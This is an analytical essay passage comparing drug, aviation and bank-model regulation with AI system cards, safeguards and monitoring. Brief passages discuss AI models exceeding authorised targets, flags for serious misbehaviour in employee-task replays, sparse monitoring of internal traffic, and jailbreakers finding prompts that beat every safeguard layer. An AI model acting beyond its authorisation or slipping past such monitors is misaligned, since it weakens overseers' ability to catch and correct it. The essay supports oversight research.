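Europe has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The FDA has kept its policy since Makary resigned as commissioner in May, but the guide is still a draft. The agency is on its second acting head since his resignation, Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*.

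System cards often support an important claim with only one test. A second test with a different design can give a different result, as it did when OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each checked whether Astra stayed within its authorised targets.

### Benefit, risk and the label

To approve a drug, the FDA has to conclude that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will use it. The FDA sets no fixed limit on side effects. A risk of one fatal reaction in 1,000 patients might be acceptable in a drug that extends the lives of people with a cancer that has no other treatment, but probably not in an arthritis painkiller when pharmacies already sell several others. The FDA also considers how uncertain the benefits and risks are, and may want larger and more certain benefits from a riskier drug.

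*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. It finds that governments commonly define how much risk is acceptable in those industries, while AI developers mostly govern themselves. Drug regulators largely decide case by case, so drugs, like AI, have no general numerical limit on risk. But the FDA earns nothing from the sale of the drugs it judges, whereas a system card gives the developer's judgement of its own product. System cards also seldom weigh specific benefits against specific dangers.

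Approval covers a stated use, dose and group of patients. The *label*, a document for doctors that can run to dozens of pages, sets these out and lists known side effects and who should not take the drug. Doctors may prescribe the painkiller for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses. System cards are much vaguer about which uses the tests support. But an AI developer can enforce some limits with filters and restricted access, while a drug company has no control over a pill once a patient has it.

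### Side effects that trials are too small to find

A few thousand people may have taken the painkiller by the time it goes on sale. The table shows the chance that at least one person in a trial has a side effect, assuming everyone takes the drug for long enough.

| True rate of the side effect | In 50 people | In 300 people | In 3,000 people | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
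| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 100 |

A single case of a condition is also not enough to blame the drug, unless the condition hardly ever occurs without it. Side effects that develop slowly are even harder to find. For long-term treatments of conditions that don't threaten life, an international guideline suggests testing a drug on about 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to take it for a year. If 1% of patients developed a problem after a year, there would be a 37% chance that none of those 100 people had it.

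The same calculations limit what a reader can conclude from a system card that reports no misbehaviour. A developer can add test runs more cheaply than a drug company can add patients, but ten thousand short runs don't show what happens to a person who uses a chatbot for three years.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach problems than older ones. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which had not shown an increase in heart attacks or strokes.

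The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 patients. Those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the results to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

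The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck had started to find out whether rofecoxib stopped growths in the bowel from coming back. Its participants didn't need a painkiller, so about half of them could take a placebo for up to three years. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported that 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib (3.6%) had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo (2.0%). Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

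After at least another year of follow-up, the counts had risen to 76 and 46, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*. The first article had reported that the danger appeared only after 18 months of use, but the journal corrected this in 2006 because the article had misdescribed the statistical test behind the claim. So the trial doesn't show that shorter use of rofecoxib was safe.

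The APPROVe results also show why the earlier trials did not detect the problem. For every 100 people followed for a year, there were about 1.5 events on rofecoxib and 0.8 on placebo. At those rates, a 12-week trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce three or four events on rofecoxib and about two on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. But if a million people with the same risk as those in APPROVe took the drug, it would cause about 7,000 extra events a year.

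Reports from doctors were also unlikely to show whether the drug caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor can't tell which ones a drug caused. A chatbot that made depression slightly more common would be just as hard to detect. System cards have no equivalent of the APPROVe trial, which had a comparison group and followed patients for years.

### Duties after approval

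After the warning in 2000, neither Merck nor the FDA ran a trial designed to measure the drug's risk to the heart. The FDA had little power to order one for a drug already on the market. Congress gave it that power in 2007, along with the power to require label changes. The FDA can also restrict who may prescribe a drug, or withdraw its approval. In the EU, a company applying for approval of a new drug must include a plan for managing the drug's risks.

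A company must report any serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can report side effects too, but most aren't required to. The FDA has updated its public database of these reports daily since August 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2025) cautions that voluntary reporting leaves gaps and that some entries are inaccurate. The reports can point to a possible side effect, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

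AI developers can monitor their products in use more easily than drugmakers can. They can search conversations for signs of harm and change or withdraw a hosted model the same day. But the incident reports they must file in California and New York are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's database to search.

### What the public gets to read, and when

| Document | When it becomes public in the United States |
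|---|---|
| Trial registration, including the main outcome | Within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment |
| Summary of a trial's results | Normally within a year of completion, but often later if the drug doesn't yet have approval |
| Label | At approval |
| The FDA's medical and statistical reviews | Within 30 days of approval, for drugs with a new active ingredient |
| Side-effect reports | Daily |
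| Refusal letters | Irregularly since 2025 |

Companies don't always keep to these deadlines. Kaplan found that they took longer than the one-year limit, on average, to post results for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The FDA's files can also have gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the reviews the FDA supplied on request for six antidepressants left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a benefit.

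A system card usually reaches the public sooner than the FDA's reviews, because it comes out with the product. But the FDA's reviewers don't work for the drug company, and their reviews record where they disagreed with it.

The public has traditionally learned much less about drugs that the FDA rejects. The FDA sends the company a *complete response letter* explaining why it can't approve the application, but for decades it usually kept these letters confidential, which left companies to describe their own rejections. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

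In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, but all of them concerned drugs it later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). That September it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It paused publication in April 2026, after lawyers for an unnamed drugmaker filed a petition, and resumed in July. In November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

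The companies' main objection is that the letters contain trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, gave a more practical reason for not publishing them, the staff time needed to black out confidential passages. The EMA publishes its assessments of refused applications as well as approved ones. AI developers in the United States have no similar duty. If a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release, California's law doesn't require it to publish a transparency report on that model.

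## How an aircraft is assessed before it may fly passengers

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified the design. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. As with drugs, the manufacturer does most of the testing and analysis, and the regulator can refuse to certify the design. Aviation regulators also set numerical limits on how often dangerous equipment failures may happen, which drug regulators and AI developers generally don't do.

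The table lists the steps a manufacturer would take to assess the safety of an electronic system it is designing to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that point the nose up or down. The steps are based on the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers.

| Step | What the manufacturer does | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| List failures | Goes through each function and asks how it could fail | Threat models |
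| Class them | Sorts the failures by their worst consequences | Capability thresholds, which mostly describe what a model can do |
| Set limits | Takes the highest allowed probability for each class from the regulator's guidance | A judgement that risk is low enough, usually without a number |
| Design | Adds backups, separation and warnings until the design should meet the limits | Layers of safeguards |
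| Verify | Checks the finished design by analysis, laboratory tests, simulators and flights | Tests of dangerous abilities and attacks on the safeguards |
| Certify | Shows the regulator that the design meets the rules | A decision by the company's own leadership |

Engineers take their methods from industry standards. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the whole development process, its *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023) covers the safety analysis, and DO-178C covers software. Manufacturers may use other methods if the regulator accepts them. The standards change slowly. The FAA's *AC 20-174* recognises ARP4754A, the previous version of the first standard, and EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes updating the safety assessment standards in the European rules.

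### Classing failures by their consequences

Before deciding how to build a system, the engineers consider what it is for and how it could fail. The elevator system, for example, could stop working, move the elevators without a command, or fail to warn the pilots of a fault. For each failure, the engineers work out the effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board, including in bad weather or during a difficult moment such as take-off. They also consider combinations of failures, because two that are minor separately can be dangerous together.

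They then put each failure into one of five classes. The limits in the table are averages per flight hour.

| Class | Typical consequences | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000, normally without a calculation |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
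| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

EASA's limits for the three most serious classes are the same. Losing all control of the elevators could crash the aircraft, so the manufacturer in the example classes it as catastrophic. Losing one of two backup channels might be classed as only minor.

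A failure's class also determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A short review of the design may be enough for a minor failure, while a catastrophic one normally requires a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities. Classing the failures is therefore one of the most important steps, because classing a failure as less severe than it is lowers the standard for all the work that follows.

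Aviation defines a catastrophe much more broadly than California's AI law, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once every million flight hours, and that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these accidents. They concluded that system failures in a new design should cause no more than one severe accident every 10 million flight hours.

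Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure on an aircraft was impractical, so regulators assumed that 100 possible failures would be catastrophic. They divided the total allowed probability equally among these, which limited each to one in a billion. EASA acknowledges in *CS-25 Amendment 24* that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily".

The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening at least once in that time. If there were 100 such possible failures, they would cause seven or eight accidents on average.

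The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion threshold because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record. It doesn't treat the threshold as a target for the accident rate, and it doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a manufacturer can't dismiss it by calculating a probability below the threshold.

AI developers could derive a limit in a similar way by starting with the highest total risk of catastrophe that a government would accept from AI models, then dividing it among developers and threat models. The division would be as arbitrary as the British one, but outsiders could argue about the numbers, which they can't do with OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized". The harder problem is that AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the decades of accidents that the British regulators started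 from.

### A fault tree for two channels

The manufacturer gives the elevator system two channels, each with its own computer and motor. Either can operate the elevator alone, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. To find out how often both fail, the engineers draw a *fault tree*, starting with the failure they want to avoid and working down through everything that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause a failure, and add the probabilities of events that could each cause it alone. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

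If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a leak that drips onto both computers. These shared failures happen once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

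| Design | Channels fail separately in the same hour | Shared cause | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 in 10 billion | None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two channels, 1% shared causes | About 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |
| Three channels, 1% shared causes | About 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |

Adding a third channel with the same weakness makes practically no difference. To meet the limit with two channels, the manufacturer would have to reduce the share of failures that have a common cause to about one in 11,000. Under the FAA's even stricter rules, failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

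The engineers search for causes that could make both of a system's channels fail. They look at what sits close together in each part of the aircraft, at outside events such as lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and at errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. To guard against these, they might move one computer to another part of the aircraft, give it a separate power supply, or buy it from a different supplier.

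AI developers face the same problem when they put several safeguards between a user and a dangerous answer. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of each filter's misses come from a weakness they share, about one in 900 gets through. Filters trained on similar examples could easily share more of their misses. A system card that reports the blocking rate of each layer should also report how often the same attack gets through all of them.

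Attackers make it more likely that an AI system's safeguards will fail together, because people who look for jailbreaks will concentrate on prompts that beat every layer. Aviation's methods help less with this problem, since a failure rate describes a worn bearing better than a person who learns from each failed attempt. SAE International leaves security threats out of ARP4761A, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, though both organizations deal with attackers separately.

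### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation for the independent channels also assumes that both work at the start of every hour. But if the second channel is only a backup, it might fail without anybody noticing, and the aircraft would keep flying with only one working channel. The FAA calls such an unnoticed failure a *latent failure*.

If the main channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the pair can meet the limit only if the chance that the backup has already failed is below 1 in 10,000. A backup that fails at the same rate reaches that level after ten hours. The manufacturer must therefore design the system to test the backup at least every ten hours, or to warn the pilots as soon as it fails.

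The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced specific limits on pairs of failures in which one is hidden and the two together could cause a catastrophe. The agency acknowledged that its earlier rules had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft with this risk. EASA had adopted similar limits in January 2020.

The missing biology filters at Anthropic's human-feedback vendors were a latent failure in this sense. A developer could borrow the aviation remedy. Once an hour, it could test every route to the model with a harmless request that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if the model answers.

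### Why flying the aircraft can't prove it

Test flights cannot practically replace this analysis. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would require about 3 billion hours without one. That would take a single aircraft flying day and night more than 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft more than 340 years. A change to the design could force the manufacturer to start again.

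Engineers get around this by testing the parts. Showing that one channel fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 channels on laboratory benches can provide in about four months. Engineers then use the fault tree to calculate a very small failure rate for the whole system from the rates for its channels. But the result depends on the channels being independent, and the same tests can't show that shared failures are rarer than one in a billion, so the regulator has to rely on design inspection and engineering judgement for that.

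The same arithmetic applies to catastrophic misuse or loss of control of an AI model. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 employee tasks was a large test by the standards of a system card, but even a perfect result could only have shown that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. A developer that wants to claim a far lower risk needs an argument that combines several safeguards, and evidence that they don't fail for the same reason.

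### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Fault trees work well for parts that wear out, but a software error is already in the program at delivery, and the same conditions trigger it every time. If both elevator channels run the same program, they share all its errors.

Engineers can find mistakes in simple equipment by testing everything it can do. The FAA accepts that this is often impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all their possible states or because there are too many to test. Regulators therefore judge software by how rigorously the manufacturer developed it and don't ask for a failure probability.

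DO-178C sorts aircraft software into five levels by how serious a failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E software can't affect safety and has no requirements to meet under the standard. The requirements get stricter from D to A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself, and someone other than the programmer must do more of the checks.

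The manufacturer also has to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. An inspector can pick a line of code and ask why it is there. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of documentation and outside checking as a model for AI developers, and argues that it has helped innovation in aviation by making legal liability more predictable.

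AI developers could adopt much of the process used for aircraft systems. They could record why they chose their training data, what they changed after each failed test and who approved the change. The filters, access controls and monitors around a model are mostly ordinary software or small models with a narrow task, so developers could also set requirements for them and trace each requirement to a test. But the billions of numbers inside a language model are set by training, and no engineer can point to the ones that carry out a given requirement. A record of careful development is therefore weaker evidence for the model itself than for the computer that controls an aircraft's elevators.

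### Certification and the manufacturer's own staff

Early in the process, the manufacturer normally agrees with the FAA on how it will show that the design meets the rules. At the end, it submits its conclusions with the failure rates it used, the precautions against multiple failures from a single cause, the assumptions it made, and the actions it expects from pilots and mechanics. The checks and procedures that the safety assessment requires go into the maintenance instructions and the flight manual, so the airline remains bound by them after delivery.

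An existing certificate doesn't automatically cover later changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer has to work out how each modification affects the safety assessment, even if it concludes in one sentence that the old assessment still applies. Readers of Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon need a similar statement for Carbon.

The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf, rather than checking every document itself. These employees know the design better than most outsiders could, and the FAA would need far more engineers to replace them. But they are judging their employer's product, and their careers depend on that employer. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed for AI companies would be outsiders working inside the company, so they would be freer to object but would know less about the product at first.

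### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its new, larger engines made the nose tend to rise in some situations. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that two crashes followed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

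The mistake began when Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The ban on single failures applies only where the result would be catastrophic, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, this design would have broken the rules, however reliable the sensor was.

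The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it, as they would any other unwanted movement of the tail. But the false reading also set off other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid what The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes as a "cacophony of alarms". In a fault tree, the false reading is a shared cause, because it triggered MCAS and also made the job harder for the pilots, who were the safeguard if MCAS malfunctioned.

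The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined this step in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB was concerned that the pilots' responses had not matched the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessment. The NTSB's chairman said the assumptions used to certify the aircraft differed from the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. The NTSB did not judge the pilots' actions in the report.

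The FAA should have caught Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its majority staff after an 18-month investigation, examines how the FAA delegated work to Boeing's staff, the conflicts of interest that resulted, and how Boeing played down MCAS and rejected a cockpit light for it. The committee's staff blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The value of a regulator's power to refuse approval therefore depends on how good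 its information is and whether it is willing to use that power.

AI developers make similar assumptions about people. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts and Anthropic's safety argument both rely on staff responding correctly and in time. A developer could test these assumptions with unannounced drills in which several alerts arrive together, some false, and publish how long staff took to respond.

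### What changed after the crashes

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and let the MAX keep flying. After the second, it grounded the aircraft by emergency order (FAA, 2021). Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. The Act gave the FAA more control over the employees who approve work on its behalf, and required manufacturers to document certain failures and how quickly pilots would respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guide implements the second requirement. A manufacturer that counts on pilots to prevent an accident should now verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can be expected to respond correctly in time. It should consult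 pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and may need to confirm its findings in a simulator. If pilots can't respond as needed, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so even in aviation, part of the argument behind a figure like one in a billion is not quantified.

Another part of the reform, on when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate, is unfinished. Boeing had certified the MAX as a change to the existing 737, which let it keep much of the older design's approval. A committee advising the FAA on the issue delivered its recommendations in December 2024. The agency asked for more information, and the committee submitted a further report on 8 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

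### What the public gets to read

Most certification evidence never becomes public. The manufacturer owns the safety assessment and can withhold it even from other companies in the industry, so a firm that wants to modify an airliner may have to redo parts of the analysis. Passengers can't read the fault tree for an airliner's elevators and have to trust that someone at the FAA or EASA has read it.

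Under international rules, the country that leads an accident investigation publishes a final report, within a year if possible. The investigators look for causes and don't assign legal blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't write regulations or certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend when it criticises a certified design. It can also publish recommendations before an investigation ends. It issued seven about the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2019, six months after the second crash.

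Before release, the public can learn far more about a new AI model from its system card than about a new airliner's safety assessment. But the public learns less after an AI incident than after an air accident, because no AI investigator has a legal right to the evidence and a duty to publish what it finds. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI cooperated, and the incident reports that developers file in California are confidential.

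Regulators may take years to act on a published recommendation. The FAA rule of August 2024 addressed two NTSB recommendations from 1999 on rudders and jammed flight controls. It also addressed one from 2014, which asked the FAA to train its engineers to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify every assumption in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, three years after that recommendation, and did not publish the guidance until 2024.

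## How banks assess their models and their capacity for loss

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what an asset is worth and how much they could lose on a bad day. A large bank may have thousands of these models and change them often. US regulators approve a few, such as those that set the capital a bank needs against trading losses, and expect the bank to check the rest itself. Regulators also test whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession.

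*Capital* is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and $10 of capital can lose $6 and still repay every depositor, but a loss of $12 would leave it $2 short.

### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which applicants for car loans will default. *Model risk* is the danger that the bank loses money because the model is wrong, or because staff use it for something it can't do. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing model risk. The guidance became known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

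The bank first enters the model in an inventory that records its purpose, owner and known weaknesses. Specialists who didn't build the model then *validate* it by examining its theory and data, trying other assumptions and looking for cases in which it fails. Regulators call this scrutiny "effective challenge". The specialists need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change.

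Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, the actual number would normally fall between about 170 and 230 through chance alone. If there are 260 defaults, the bank should look for a cause, such as a recession or a mistake in the model. The bank also limits what staff may use the model for, because a model built from the records of salaried car buyers may be useless for a self-employed person who wants a mortgage.

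An AI developer's equivalent of a validator would be someone who did not help design a safety test and could stop the company from relying on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends another practice from finance, making one person responsible for each type of risk and having these people meet regularly as a committee.

### What replaced SR 11-7

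On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It keeps the inventory, the validation and the comparison with outcomes, but gives banks more freedom. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if it gives more attention to the model's limits. The regulators consider the rigour of a validation more important than the validators' position in the organisation.

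The guidance covers traditional statistical models, such as a formula that scores loan applications, and some AI. A footnote excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as a chatbot that discusses a loan with a customer, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the general rules for sound management, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The regulators planned to ask the public how banks use AI, but had not yet done so when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July.

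Banks that buy a model from a supplier often can't see its code or data. The guidance still recommends that they validate the model and monitor how well it works. A bank could do the same with a language model by starting with the developer's system card and checking it against the bank's own records of the model's mistakes.

### The Basel backtest

*Backtesting* compares past predictions with outcomes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, introduced the best-known version in 1996. Every day, a bank estimates a trading loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. If the estimates are accurate, losses should exceed them on an average of 2.5 days out of 250 trading days, which is about a year.

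Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original rules, a bank in the green zone had to hold capital of at least three times its estimated ten-day loss. The multiple rose from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone and was 4 in the red zone. For an estimated loss of $100 million, five breaches would raise the requirement from $300 million to $340 million, and ten would raise it to $400 million. The committee has since changed the loss measure and lowered the multiples, but kept the zones.

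A correct model can also have many breaches in a year by chance. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches is C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances for five to nine breaches add up to 10.8%, so about one correct model in nine falls in the yellow zone. The table also includes two models that underestimate losses.

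| True chance of a breach each day | Average breaches a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

If a bank's losses exceed its model's limit twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. A yellow result is ambiguous too, so the regulator listens to the bank's explanation before deciding what to do. After a red result, it normally presumes that the model is wrong. Real breaches tend to cluster because markets stay turbulent for weeks, so a correct model is more likely to have a very bad year than the table suggests.

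### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office held positions so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In January the unit was exceeding its limit on estimated daily losses. At the end of that month the bank approved a new model that cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million, which put the unit back under its limit. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the unit's portfolio had tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

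JPMorgan's own review found that staff had run the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, one formula divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The sum is always twice the average, so the error halved every measured change and made the market look calmer than it was.

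SR 11-7 was already in force, and JPMorgan had a separate group to review models. But the group required only limited backtesting of the new model and didn't analyse the results well enough. The unit that developed the model also wanted a lower estimate, so the reviewers had good reason to be suspicious of a change that halved the estimate just when it was over the limit.

Backtesting after approval would have been a slow remedy. If a bank's 99% limit is half as high as it should be and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the limit on about 12% of days. The fifth breach would come after about 40 trading days on average, and the tenth after about 80. JPMorgan stopped using the new model after a little over 70 trading days. The breaches might also have gone unrecorded if the traders' valuations were unreliable. The bank later lost confidence in those valuations and restated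 its first-quarter results.

An AI developer can also replace a test just when its model is about to fail it, which is another reason to publish scores on both the old and new versions.

### Backtesting an AI developer's forecasts

OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks with GPT-6 Astra before release and got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about six in every 10,000 tasks. It could have used this result to forecast the daily rate of such flags in internal use and set a limit that it expected the rate to exceed on only one day in 100. After release, it could have published how often the actual rate exceeded this limit.

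The Basel test uses a year of daily results, but a bank's investments change daily, so the test mainly checks the bank's method of forecasting. An AI developer could test its own method by pooling forecasts about different behaviours and models. It would then not need a year of results from one model, which may be replaced sooner. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after 69 days. Ten system cards with 25 forecasts each would provide 250 forecasts, and five or more breaches would be a reason to examine how the company makes them. One surprise could cause several breaches at once, as it can for a bank.

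A developer could cheat by setting every limit far too high. Banks are discouraged from doing this because a higher loss estimate requires them to hold more capital, but an AI developer would face no such requirement. A perfect record would therefore be suspicious. If the 99% limits were accurate, there would be only about an 8% chance of seeing no breaches in 250 independent forecasts.

An AI model's misbehaviour is also harder to count than a bank's losses. The losses appear in the bank's accounts if its valuations are honest, but an AI developer learns of an unauthorised action only if a person or a monitoring system notices it. Anthropic monitors only 0.2% of some internal traffic. If it picks that share at random, it has a 37% chance of missing every one of 500 separate incidents in that traffic.

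The regulators' guidance recommends comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. AI risk reports also rely heavily on it, so Anthropic could, for example, attach a probability to "somewhat likely" and later count how often the events it described that way happened. But this only works for events that happen fairly often. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in 1,000 a year, there would still be a 99% chance of ten years passing without one. A decade without a catastrophe therefore couldn't show that the yearly chance was as low as one in 10,000.

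### Stress tests

A 99% loss limit also doesn't show how much the bank will lose on the worst day in 100. Regulators estimate extreme losses with *stress tests*, which model what would happen to a bank in a hypothetical crisis. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks this year. It wrote the scenario, collected data on each bank's loans and investments, and calculated the results with its own models, so a bank can't improve its result by choosing a milder recession or a model that predicts smaller losses.

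| In the severe scenario | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to 10% | Rises to 10% |
| Economic output | Falls 7.8% | Falls 4.6% |
| House prices | Fall 33% | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 50% | Fall 58% |

In the 2026 scenario, the banks would lose nearly $708 billion. Their highest-quality capital would fall from 12.8% of their risk-weighted assets to 11.2%, then recover to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank would stay above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

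The drop of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since at least 2020. The Federal Reserve projected heavier loan losses than in 2025, but higher interest income more than made up for them. This was partly because its models project more income in a crisis for banks with strong recent income. The reassuring result depends on that projection, which may be right, but regulators' models can be wrong, as can banks' own models.

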